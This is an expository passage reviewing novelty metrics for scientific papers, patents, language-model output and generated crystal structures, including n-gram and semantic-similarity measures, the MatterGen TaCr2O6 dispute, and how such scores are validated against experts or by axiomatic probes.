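A single stray paper can change the distance to the nearest neighbour, so researchers often measure distance to several neighbours. Haoyang Su and colleagues (2024) averaged the distances to the five most similar abstracts. Wu (2025), in *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, measured four quantities for each of about 105,000 economics papers: the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, the average distance to its *k* nearest, the number of papers within a fixed radius, and an estimate of the local density. Wu combined these into one isolation score and measured how fast each paper's neighbourhood had been changing.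 Isolated papers tended to be more disruptive, while those in fast-changing areas drew more citations. Papers that cite unusual pairs of journals, by contrast, tend to be less disruptive, so distance from other papers and unusual citations are evidently different kinds of novelty.

### Allowing for crowded fields

A distance that is normal in one field can be extreme in another. Thousands of papers in a crowded field may discuss nearly the same thing in nearly the same words, while even close colleagues in a small field may work on quite different topics. A fixed threshold for "far" would therefore flag ordinary papers in the small field and miss unusual ones in the crowded field.

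The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000 to find odd records in databases, compares each point's density with that of its neighbours. To score an idea, the program finds its *k* nearest papers and measures the distance to each. If a paper is closer to the idea than to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour, the program uses the larger distance, so that very small distances don't have a big effect. The idea's density is 1 divided by the average of these distances. The program computes the density of each of the *k* papers in the same way, then divides their average density by the idea's. A result near 1 means the idea is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a result well above 1 means it is more isolated. In 2023, Jeon and colleagues applied this method to embeddings of paper titles.

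Relative neighbor density, which Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, designed for ideas generated by AI, uses a ranking instead of a ratio:

1. Find the 100 papers nearest to the idea.
2. Average the idea's distance to the nearest 50 of them.
3. For each of the 100 papers, average its distance to its own 50 nearest papers.
4. The score is the percentage of the 100 papers whose average is no larger than the idea's.

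The name "density" is confusing because steps 2 and 3 compute an average distance, so a larger number means a sparser region. Wang and colleagues chose 100 and 50 by experiment. Too few neighbours make the estimate unreliable, and too many hide the local differences that the method is meant to detect. They ran the method on about 25 million papers from PubMed, the biomedical database, and 2.6 million preprints.

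A small example shows why the choice of method matters. Suppose that papers lie on a line, although real embeddings have about a thousand dimensions. Five papers on image recognition are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and six papers on a rare disease are at 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150. Idea A, on image recognition, is at 7, and idea B, on the disease, is at 124.

The paper nearest to A is 3 units away and the paper nearest to B is 4 units away, so B is more novel by minimum distance. Suppose relative neighbor density uses the three nearest papers in step 1 and the two nearest in steps 2 and 3. A's average distance is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, while its neighbors' averages are 1.5, 1 and 1. All three are smaller, so A scores 100. B's average is (4 + 6)/2 = 5, but its three neighbors all average 10, so B scores 0.

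| Measure | Idea A (crowded field) | Idea B (sparse field) | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 3 | 4 | B |
| Average distance to two nearest | 3.5 | 5 | B |
| Local outlier factor, *k* = 2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | A |
| Relative neighbor density | 100 | 0 | A |

Idea A is further from its field's papers than they are from one another, while B's distance is typical of its field. This favours the relative measures for comparing ideas across fields. Wang and colleagues found that the average distance to the five nearest papers separated new papers from old ones well within computer science and within medicine, but was worse than chance when they mixed the two fields.

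The adjustment has two drawbacks. Relative neighbor density cannot exceed 100, so an idea at position 50, in the empty space between the two fields, would get the same score as A. Wang and colleagues also argue that scores are comparable across fields because they have the same distribution in every field. If so, the average score cannot show that one field is producing more original work than another, and a lab would learn little from it about whether its model was more inventive in chemistry than in biology.

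### When distance misleads

Renaming an old idea can make it look new. Suppose a model proposes "affine trend harmonisation", which turns out to be linear regression. If "harmonisation" is new to the corpus and the text has 60 other distinct words, it creates 60 new word pairs, nearly four times the median for a patent. Arts and colleagues partly prevent this by deleting words that occur in only one patent. But this also excludes a word for a truly new idea until a second patent uses it, so a patent's count of new words can change after its filing date.

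Words with several meanings, which Wu notes can bias keyword methods, cause the opposite error. A patent on battery cells and one on blood cells both use the word "cell", so they look more alike than they are.

Biomedical researchers can avoid some of this with MeSH, a controlled vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to label papers by subject. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers Using the Latent Distances* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores papers by the distance between their MeSH terms, measured in three ways: how closely past papers have linked the terms, how similar their meanings are, and how far apart they are in the MeSH hierarchy. Fixed labels remove most synonyms, but a concept with no label yet has to be put under the nearest existing one. Few fields outside biomedicine have such a vocabulary.

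A new idea expressed in old words is harder to detect. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. The sentences "Acid, not bacteria, causes ulcers" and "Bacteria, not acid, cause ulcers" contain the same words after stemming, so a method that counts words gives them a similarity of 1. An embedding might separate them slightly, but would still place them close together because they are about the same subject. Kelly's *q* ranks both pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth of patents, though scanning errors in old documents or slow uptake could also explain those two results.

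Nonsense, such as a string of random technical terms, would usually be far from every real paper and could get a perfect score on relative neighbor density. Badly written text can also score too high. Wang (2024), in *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia and scored papers by how improbable their wording was under the model. The measure correctly rated "room" temperature as more surprising than "low" temperature in a sentence about observing quantum entanglement. But eight papers with very high scores did not strike experts as novel. Two of these were full of mathematical notation, and another had odd syntax and informal wording.

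The choice of text model can reverse a conclusion. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measures the average similarity of patents issued in the same year, from 1836 to 2023. With a modern embedding model, similarity fell steadily, which suggests that inventors were spreading out into different areas. With TF-IDF, it rose from 1850 to 1950 and then levelled off. Ganguli and colleagues trust the embedding result more because that model agreed better with human judgements of similarity. Independent evidence also supports it, since cases in which two inventors separately claimed the same invention became rarer. Researchers who compare a model's ideas with human ones rarely have such evidence, so they should at least check whether the comparison gives the same ranking under several embedding models.

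The score also depends on which documents the researcher searched and when they were published. Arts and colleagues found the first use of "flash memory" in a US patent granted in 1991, but engineers at Toshiba had described the technology at a conference in 1984. Wang and colleagues used the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer as an example of an idea that is not novel, because thousands of similar papers now exist. That is correct for someone proposing the transformer today, but to measure how new it was in 2017, they would have had to exclude everything published since. A model's training data also differs from the documents these researchers searched.

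Some knowledge is never published. The Supreme Court observed in *KSR* that people in many fields seldom write about obvious techniques. An idea can therefore be far from every published paper because every practitioner knows it, or because they all know it is not worth doing.

### How far Swanson's proposal was from earlier papers

Swanson's fish-oil proposal would probably have passed the novelty test in patent law, since no single document had suggested treating Raynaud's syndrome with fish oil. Whether the proposal was obvious is harder to judge. A skilled doctor who had read the research on both fish oil and Raynaud's might have predicted that thinner blood would help, but the two literatures did not cite each other.

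Swanson's proposal would score zero for new words, because "fish", "oil", "viscosity" and "Raynaud" were all familiar in medicine. It would score higher on new word pairs. Suppose a summary has four words about the disease, three about the treatment and three about the blood. Then 12 of its 45 word pairs join a disease word to a treatment word, and those 12 could be new. But any unrelated substance would score just as high, and the count would change if Swanson had written "eicosapentaenoic acid", an active ingredient of fish oil, instead of "fish oil".

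An embedding would probably place Swanson's proposal to treat Raynaud's with fish oil between the literatures on the two. If those literatures are 60 degrees apart and the proposal is halfway between them, its cosine distance from each is 1 − cos 30°, or 0.13. If papers within each literature are typically 0.05 apart and no papers lie between the two literatures, the proposal's relative neighbor density is 100. But Swanson's argument depended on blood viscosity and platelets, which had literatures of their own. If many of those papers lie about 0.05 from the proposal and 0.08 from one another, the score drops to 0. More research on the link that made the idea plausible would therefore make it look less novel, while a proposal to treat Raynaud's with an arbitrary substance would have few neighbors to lower its score.

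## Distance from the training data

Patent and paper scores compare a document with the published record. Evidence of generalization needs a comparison with the text the model learned from.

Few people can make the second comparison, because the companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training data. Researchers therefore study weaker models with public training data, such as Pythia (trained on the Pile), OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM from Hugging Face. To test GPT or Claude, researchers could search another large sample of the web instead. A match would suggest copying, but finding no match would show little, because the source might be in the training data but not in the sample.

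### Counting unseen word sequences

An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the training data. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues introduced the measure in 2021 with a set of tests called RAVEN. They applied it to small models trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Of the models' two-token sequences, 2 to 3 percent were new, compared with 6 percent in human writing that the models had not seen. For longer sequences, the models' text was more novel than the human writing.

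*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) extended the test to the whole Pile, which has 334 billion tokens. Its toy example uses letters as tokens, with "hello" and "world" as the training data and "lloyd" as the model's output.

| *n* | Sequences in "lloyd" | New sequences | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
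| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

Novelty cannot fall as *n* increases, because any sequence that contains a new sequence is also new. Merrill and colleagues also measured, at each position, the length of the longest run of tokens ending there that occurs in the training data. For "lloyd" these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, which average 1.4.

Checking every sequence against 334 billion tokens would normally take far too long. Their program, Rusty-DAWG, builds a kind of index that biologists use for genomes, and search time does not grow with the size of the corpus. But the index is large, at about 330 gigabytes for each of the 30 parts they split the Pile into.

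The Pile's validation set was held back from training, but 2.4 percent of the sampled documents appeared word for word in the training data, and a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with it. Merrill and colleagues therefore switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date as their human writing for comparison. The table compares these with text from the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

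| Sequence length | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia showed the reverse of the pattern reported in RAVEN. It combined neighbouring tokens in ways absent from its training data slightly more often than people did, but it also reproduced long passages more often. Many of the copied passages were software licences and standard lines of code. One 64-token run from the Apache License occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

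N-gram novelty depends partly on how the model picks its words. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable next tokens, reduced the share of new 10-token sequences from 93 to 71 percent. A comparison between two models is therefore only fair if their sampling settings match.

Larger models copied more. The average match with the training data was 4.2 tokens long for the 70-million-parameter Pythia, 4.7 for human text, and 6.2 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Short matches alone don't show generalization, because the smallest model had shorter matches than human text but is too small to stay coherent for long.

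### Multiplying in quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tried to fix this by combining originality with quality in a harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

Originality is the share of unseen n-grams, with *n* set at 4, 5 or 6 because almost no shorter sequences are new and almost all longer ones are. Quality is a rating from OpenAI's GPT-4o, rescaled from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean of originality and quality stays close to the lower score, so random words with an originality of 0.95 and a quality of 0.05 score 0.095, while a text with 0.6 on both scores 0.6.

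OLMo and Pythia models answered 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry to order, and solving a practical problem with household objects. Before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models mostly scored below the human answers. The gap was widest on the household problems. At *n* = 5, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo scored 0.52 for originality against 0.60 for the human answers, and 0.46 for quality against 0.91. After post-training, the same model scored 0.59 on the poetry task, against 0.36 for the human lines.

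Larger models scored higher in most comparisons, the opposite of what Merrill and colleagues found. On the household problems, increasing OLMo from 1 to 7 billion parameters raised its quality from 0.28 to 0.46 and left its originality almost unchanged. The combined score rose mainly because the larger model gave better answers, so the increase is weak evidence about how far the model gets from its training data.

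Attempts to get more novel text from a finished model mostly traded originality against quality. Raising the temperature made OLMo's text more original, but past a certain point its quality fell faster than its originality rose. The ICLR 2026 conference version of the paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds a newer model family, OLMo-2, and more cautiously states that only "some" of the models without post-training produce text less novel than human writing from the internet.

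Scores on an earlier metric, the Creativity Index of Ximing Lu and colleagues, fell after post-training, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues found that originality rose. Padmakumar's group suggests that the difference may come from the reference corpus, because Lu's group searched a large sample of internet text and Padmakumar's searched the models' own training data.

### What professional writers thought

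An unseen sequence may or may not seem creative to a reader. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short fiction closely. Half of the passages came from *The New Yorker*, and models wrote the rest on the same subjects. The writers judged whether individual expressions made sense alone, fitted the passage, and were surprising or original. An expression counted as creative if it passed all three tests. The study collected 8,618 such judgements.

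Writers were more likely to call an expression creative when its wording was unseen, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. But about 91 percent of the judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions were that they were not creative, partly because creative phrases are rare. The writers found only 7 percent of all expressions original. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses very common words in a common order.

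For the two OLMo models, but not for human writers, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context. This is a serious problem for using the novelty score to compare models with people, because a high score may reflect invention in a human story but a mistake in a model's. A smaller test with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 produced phrases such as "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which was extremely novel but which a writer marked as not fitting the passage. Saakyan and colleagues could only estimate n-gram novelty for those two models because they had no access to the training data.

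### Distance in meaning from the whole corpus

Counting word sequences also misses paraphrase. "The heart pushes blood around the body" and "blood circulates because the heart pumps it" share no four-word sequence, so a model that turned one into the other would get the highest possible score for originality.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, a paper they revised in 2026, compare meanings. They define the semantic novelty of an output *y* as

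min over *d* in *C* of [1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*))]

Here *C* is the training corpus, *d* is a document in it, and φ turns a text into an embedding. Other researchers use the same minimum distance on papers, but here the reference corpus is all of a model's pretraining data.

Nobody can compute this exactly against trillions of words, so Davydov and colleagues approximate it in three stages.

1. **Retrieve.** They cut the corpus into pieces of 512 tokens, with each piece overlapping the next by 50, and compute an embedding for every piece. For each output, a search program finds the 100 pieces with the closest embeddings.
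2. **Re-rank.** They cut the output and those 100 pieces into shorter chunks of a chosen length, from 50 to 500 tokens. A slower and more precise model, which compares texts token by token, finds the best match for each chunk.
3. **Calibrate.** They run human-written text that is not in the corpus through the same two stages and take the median similarity. They then divide the model's scores by it.

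The last stage is necessary because even new human text resembles something in a corpus that large. Suppose the best match for a model's chunk has a similarity of 24 and the median for human chunks is 20. Dividing 24 by 20 gives a calibrated score of 1.2, so the model's chunk is closer to the training data than new human writing usually is. A score below 1 means that it is further away, so lower scores mean more novelty.

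Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and its successor SmolLM2, each in two sizes, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The embeddings and index files come to about 20 terabytes and took about 8,000 hours to produce on a high-end graphics processor. Once they exist, a new test takes little computing time. All the results on one benchmark took an hour and a half on the same kind of processor.

When the models continued a human document after reading its first 1,000 tokens, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher, so both were about as far from the training data as a person's continuation. Without a document to continue, they stayed closer to the training data, probably because they defaulted to the most common topics. In these unprompted texts, similarity declined as the chunks got longer, but more slowly than n-gram overlap, which dropped almost to zero. Davydov and colleagues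 conclude that models reuse training material over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested.

For the other tests, Davydov and colleagues kept only answers that counted as correct, since nonsense is also far from the training data. Correct solutions to GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, were mostly about as close to the training data as the reference solutions, because there are few ways to write out a simple calculation. Rewritten passages and answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, were further away. SmolLM2 models that had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, scored as more novel than the untuned versions on all three tasks. They take this as a sign that tuning teaches models to compose answers in new ways.

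### Small models and swallowed gum

Davydov and colleagues also report that smaller models produce more novel outputs than larger ones. In SmolLM2, this held in five of six comparisons, which covered the tuned and untuned versions on each task. They think this is because larger models memorise more, as Merrill and colleagues had said of their own result.

Another possible explanation is that each model's score covers only the questions it answered correctly, and these differed between models. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 solved 394 of the maths problems, while the untuned 360-million-parameter one solved 40, which are probably among the easiest. When the models wrote without a prompt and their outputs were not filtered for correctness, the untuned small model was closer to the training data at nearly every length.

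| Study | What it measures | Larger models are |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | Unseen word sequences | Less novel |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Unseen sequences and quality together | Mostly more novel |
| Davydov and colleagues, correct answers | Distance in meaning | Mostly less novel (SmolLM2) |
| Davydov and colleagues, no prompt | Distance in meaning | More novel (untuned SmolLM2) |

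Even if the effect is real, it counts against treating novelty as a signal of generalization. The larger model solved almost ten times as many maths problems, so the "more novel" model generalizes worse.

The effect also depends on the human text used for calibration. When Davydov and colleagues replaced the TruthfulQA reference answers with other approved answers, the two tuned SmolLM2 models swapped places in the ranking. Dividing both models' scores by the same number could not have reordered them, so presumably each model had its own divisor, taken from the reference answers to the questions it got right.

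The examples raise further doubts. One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer is that it passes through your digestive system. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model answered that swallowing gum is not harmful and scored 4.88, extremely close to the training data. The tuned version warned that gum can block the digestive system, especially in people with health conditions, and scored 0.51. The grading counted both answers as correct.

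Doctors have reported such blockages, but they are rare and mostly involve children who swallowed a lot of gum. The tuned answer is therefore not quite false, but it would leave a reader with roughly the misconception the question was meant to catch. It moved away from the reference answer and got a higher novelty score, but it doesn't seem new, since parents have given children this warning for generations and a web-sized corpus must contain it many times.

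In a maths example, the untuned and tuned models both answered, in almost the same words, that a car travelling at half of 60 miles per hour takes 480/30 = 16 hours. The untuned model's answer scored 1.31 and the tuned model's 0.73. Such a large gap between near-identical texts suggests that the score for a single answer is mostly noise, or that the two models had different divisors.

When another question asked how many people are in your family, the tuned model apologised and said that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. This reply scored 0.52. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning had explicitly taught the model this sort of reply, but their index covers only the pretraining data, so a stock phrase from later training counts as new. This can explain only part of the effect of tuning, because Padmakumar and colleagues included post-training data in their search and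 still found that the tuned OLMo was more original.

Davydov and colleagues checked their scores against the judgement of one person, who read 149 pairs of answers, one from the tuned model and one from the untuned model, and picked the more novel or creative answer from each pair. The person's choice agreed with the score 83 percent of the time. But the tuned model's answers are often longer and more detailed, and a reader might prefer them for that reason alone.

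### The dispute over TaCr2O6

Text is hard to match because people can express one idea in many ways. But even for crystals, whose atoms repeat in a fixed pattern that a computer can compare with a database, the answer depends on the matching rule, as a dispute over one crystal shows.

MatterGen is a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained it on 607,683 structures from two databases of computed materials. They counted a generated structure as new if it matched nothing in a larger reference set, which also included crystals made in the laboratory. To test the model, they requested materials that strongly resist compression, with a target of 200 gigapascals. They tried to make four of the thousands of candidates and succeeded with one, the tantalum chromium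 oxide TaCr2O6, whose resistance they measured at up to 169 gigapascals. Microsoft called the compound "a novel material" in a post titled *MatterGen*.

The difficulty is that some crystals are disordered. In an ordered crystal, each position in the repeating pattern holds a particular element, while in a disordered one, similar elements share positions at random. The same position might hold tantalum in one copy of the pattern and chromium in the next. Computer simulations usually handle only ordered crystals, so databases contain many ordered versions of materials that are actually disordered. MatterGen proposed an ordered TaCr2O6, but the version made in the laboratory was disordered.

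Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this material was already known. Chemists described a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971, and others worked out its structure a year later. The published diagrams of the older compound and this one look different, but rotating one by 90 degrees makes them identical. The older compound was in the reference set MatterGen's makers used to check novelty, and at least three ordered stand-ins for it, listed as TaCrO4, were in the training data.

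Juelsholt also reanalysed the X-ray measurements. The original analysis had set the thermal motion of the atoms to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions of the elements. With realistic thermal motion, the estimated share of metal sites filled by tantalum was about 43 percent, closer to the known compound's 50 percent than to the 33 percent MatterGen had proposed. The known compound also resists compression better, at 181 gigapascals.

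Zeni and colleagues had written a matching program to deal with disorder. It lowered the share of a million generated structures that counted as new from 68 percent under the standard matcher to 61 percent. In a search for strong magnets, it reduced the number of stable, distinct and new candidates from 248 to 59.

However, their program compares two ordered crystals only if they have the same elements in the same ratio, and it compares an ordered crystal with a disordered one only if the proportions agree to within 10 percent. TaCr2O6 has twice as much chromium as tantalum, while TaCrO4 has equal amounts of the two, so the program would not have compared TaCr2O6 with the ordered stand-ins and probably skipped the disordered compound too.

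| Matching rule | Is TaCr2O6 new? |
|---|---|
| Same elements in the same ratio | Yes |
| Proportions within 10 percent | Probably yes |
| Same structure, any mixture of the two metals | No |

Juelsholt writes in his subtitle that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", which goes a little too far. He accepts that nobody had reported this exact composition, and the disordered compound was in the reference set, not the training set. But he is right that it is a poor example of discovery. Mixed oxides of tantalum and chromium share this structure over a continuous range of compositions, from no tantalum to tantalum on more than half of the metal sites. A compound with tantalum on a third of its metal sites lies between known ones, which makes it a very clear case of interpolation. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites the case as evidence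 that disorder remains difficult for generative models.

### Swapping one element for another

Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, tested for recombination in thousands of crystals from five models, including a version of MatterGen, by comparing them with a smaller training set. For each generated crystal, they found up to six similar training crystals, replaced their atoms with the generated crystal's elements, and used a simulation to settle each result into a stable structure. If any of these structures matched the generated crystal, they classed the generated crystal as a substitution. Chemists have long used substitution to find new compounds.

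| Source of crystals | Copies of training crystals | Reachable by substitution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3% | 80.3% | 11.4% |
| Known crystals held out of training | 5.4% | 88.4% | 6.2% |

Among stable and chemically plausible crystals, the usual novelty check would count 79.5 percent of MatterGen's as new because it removes only exact copies, while the stricter test counts 18.9 percent. Chemeleon2's developers trained it specifically to avoid copying known crystals. It copied less but produced more substitutions, so rewarding a model for passing one matching rule did not push it much further from its training data.

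Most of the known crystals held out of training (bottom row) were also reachable by substitution, which suggests that human chemists had mostly been recombining too. MatterGen produced a larger share that substitution could not explain, though some of these may still have a simple route from a training crystal outside the six that Negishi and Walsh tried.

The models' outputs varied with crystal symmetry and with the density of training examples. Among cubic crystals, the most symmetrical kind, every one of MatterGen's plausible outputs was a copy or a substitution, even though the training data covered under 5 percent of the possible cubic patterns. Negishi and Walsh attribute the copies to memorisation where examples are scarce. The crystals that were neither copies nor substitutions, and so looked newest, mostly had low symmetry and clustered where training examples were plentiful, which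 they interpret as interpolation.

### Which examples caused an output

All these methods search for training examples that resemble an output. Training data attribution instead estimates an example's causal effect, meaning how the model's behaviour would change if that example had not been in the training data. The two approaches can pick out different examples. Suppose a model suggests fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome. A similarity search might return a recent health article that mentions both, even though the model learned the link from hundreds of earlier summaries of Swanson's work and would have made the same suggestion without the article.

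The direct way to find out is to remove an example and train the model again, which would be absurdly expensive for each of billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. For a training example *z* and an output *y*,

influence ≈ ∇*L*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* measures how badly the model predicts a text, and its gradient ∇*L* lists the parameter changes that would alter that prediction fastest. If *y* and *z* have similar gradients, learning *z* also made *y* more likely, and the influence is positive. *H* corrects for how sensitive the model is to each change. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it.

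This still takes a great deal of computation. Davydov and colleagues know of only one study that scored an entire pretraining corpus. In a 2023 study of influence functions in large language models, Roger Grosse and colleagues first narrowed down the candidate documents by the words they shared with the output. This filter makes the results depend partly on resemblance again, because it may exclude a document that taught the model a general skill but shares no unusual words with the output. Even so, Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential passages for larger models tended to share themes with the output, while those for small models mostly shared its wording.

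OLMoTrace, a tool for the OLMo models, searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that appear word for word in an output. Davydov and colleagues class it with other n-gram methods, which match text instead of estimating causal influence so that they can search all the training data.

Attribution can also miss the influence of duplicated training examples. Pythia presumably reproduced the software licence because the Pile contains about 45,000 copies of it. Deleting any one copy would change almost nothing, so a method that scores examples one at a time could rate every copy as unimportant, even though together they caused the output.

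## How novelty scores are validated

Two scores can rate the same document in opposite ways. Swanson's proposal, for example, had a relative neighbor density of either 0 or 100. Researchers have two main ways to check whether a score measures novelty. They compare it with the judgement of experts who have read the work, or they change the reference corpus in a way that should raise or lower a document's score and see whether it does. For example, adding a copy of a paper to the corpus should lower the paper's score.

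Neither test is enough alone. Experts may mistake a paper's good execution for novelty, and a score that moves in the right direction can still be high for nonsense.

### Comparing scores with expert tags

F1000Prime was a service in which senior biomedical researchers recommended papers and tagged them with labels such as "new finding" or "confirmation". In *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) used these tags to test two novelty scores on 23,206 papers from 2013 to 2015. The commonness score identifies novelty by rare pairs of cited journals, and the first-time score by pairs that had not appeared before.

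They predicted that papers with higher scores would have more of the tags that indicate something new, but no more of the other tags. The table shows how the expected number of tags changed when a score rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between papers.

| Tag | Prediction | Commonness score | First-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New finding | More | +7% | −4% |
| Interesting hypothesis | More | +18% | +2% |
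| Technical advance | More | +29% | 0% |
| Novel drug target | More | +59% | −4% |
| Confirmation | No more | −13% | −1% |
| Negative or null results | No more | −20% | −5% |

The commonness score matched every prediction. The first-time score matched only three, and a simple score based on new keywords did no better. Bornmann and colleagues therefore recommended the commonness score and questioned the first-time one.

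Their case against the first-time score probably contains a calculation error. They report values as low as −152.86, but the formula adds terms between 0 and 1, so it cannot give a negative number. The error may not matter much, because the results were similar when they sorted papers into just three groups by novelty.

The evidence for the commonness score is also weaker than the table suggests. A rise of one standard deviation takes the average paper from 0.85 "new finding" tags to about 0.91. Even for drug targets, the pseudo R-squared, a rough measure of how much a statistical model improves on guessing the average, was under 3 percent. The score can help show that one large group of papers is a little more novel than another, but it is almost useless for judging a single paper. Every paper in the study also had a recommendation from at least one expert, so the test cannot show whether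 the score separates new ideas from worthless ones, which is what anyone sorting through an AI model's ideas needs it to do.

### The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge

The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, a much larger comparison with experts, ran from September 2025 to June 2026. The UK Metascience Unit launched it, and the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex designed it with RAND Europe. The organisers argued that existing measures had not entered mainstream use because nobody had validated them at scale and across fields. They offered £300,000 to the team whose indicator best predicted expert ratings.

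*Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* (Demes, 2026) describes the design. The organisers drew a random sample of recent publications from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and gave experts in each field the full text to rate. Entrants never saw the ratings, and the evaluators did not know which team had submitted which scores. The organisers left the definition of novelty to the experts, so a new dataset could count as much as a new theory.

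Accounts of the dataset's size differ. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot…*, gives over 41,000 experts and 37,480 papers. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* gives the same figures rounded, with over 40,000 raters and close to 38,000 papers. But *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026), announcing the winning team, mentions 100,000 publications. The most likely explanation is that entrants scored 100,000 papers and experts rated only about 37,500 of them.

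There were about 1.1 experts per paper, so most papers probably had a single rating unless many experts rated several. One person's opinion of a paper's novelty is noisy, so even a perfect indicator of novelty would often fail to match it. Sarah Otner, who led the project at Sussex, said the aim was to model what "noisy, disagreeable humans do".

Thirty teams took part, and a group from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany won with a method called LENS (LLM-Evaluated Novelty and Significance). As Demes explains, a language model reads the paper and a selection of the works it cites, and reconstructs what the field knew at the time, including its open questions. The model then looks for what the paper adds, such as a new method or a surprising result, and weighs arguments for and against its novelty. It gives a score from 0 to 100, an interval for its confidence and a written justification.

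The public accounts from Sussex, RAND Europe, OpenAlex and the Jülich team give no accuracy figure. They agree that LENS came closest to the experts, though the Jülich announcement says it led on all the criteria and Demes says it led on most. Ben Steyn of the UK Metascience Unit said that computers can detect the experts' consensus more reliably than a given human can. That would be impressive, but without a published correlation, outsiders can't tell how closely LENS matched the experts.

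LENS also measures something broader than distance from earlier work. Samuel Kieling of the Jülich team said that novelty "does not simply mean dissimilarity" and that the contribution to scientific progress matters. A high LENS score therefore reflects both how new a paper is and how much it achieves. The organisers have validated LENS only on journal articles. A model's two-paragraph research idea has no results and often no references, so the competition doesn't show how well LENS would score such an idea.

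### Testing whether scores move correctly

*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) tests novelty metrics without expert ratings. A paper's score should fall when someone adds a copy of it to the reference corpus, and checking this doesn't require knowing how novel the paper really is. Software engineers use a similar method, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output is unknown.

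Liu and Zhai propose three axioms, which any sensible score should satisfy on average:

- Redundancy: the score falls as the reference pool covers more of the paper's content.
- Relevance: the score rises as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- Temporality: the score falls as the pool moves later in time, because later work will have absorbed more of the paper's ideas.

One study sampled 100 papers from each of ten topics in AI research, including drug discovery and code generation. For each paper, it built a pool of earlier papers on the same topic, then changed the pool in controlled ways, called probes.

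The simplest redundancy probe adds an exact copy of the paper to its own pool. Another adds a paraphrase by a language model told to share no phrase longer than four words with the original. A harder one splits the paper's title and abstract into about seven claims, paraphrases them, and adds some of them to the abstracts of other papers in the pool, one claim per paper. At 25 percent coverage, it adds about two claims, and the score should drop a little because part of the paper now appears in other papers.

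For relevance, they replaced the pool with papers from a distant topic or removed the works cited by the paper being scored. For time, they sorted the pool by date and split it into four windows with equal numbers of papers. A paper should look more novel against the oldest window than against the newest. They also used a window of papers published after the scored paper, which should make it look less novel.

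The table gives the percentage of papers whose score changed in the correct direction. Minimum distance and relative neighbor density are the embedding measures that compare a paper with its nearest neighbours. NovaScore uses a language model to split a document into claims and checks whether the pool already contains each one. The last column shows results for the novelty check from the AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The check searches the literature and then asks a language model whether the idea is new. Liu and Zhai tested this check on only three of the ten topics because of its cost.

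| Probe | Minimum distance | Relative neighbor density | NovaScore | AI Scientist's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy added | 100 | 99 | 73 | 70 |
| Paraphrase added | 99 | 97 | 49 | 73 |
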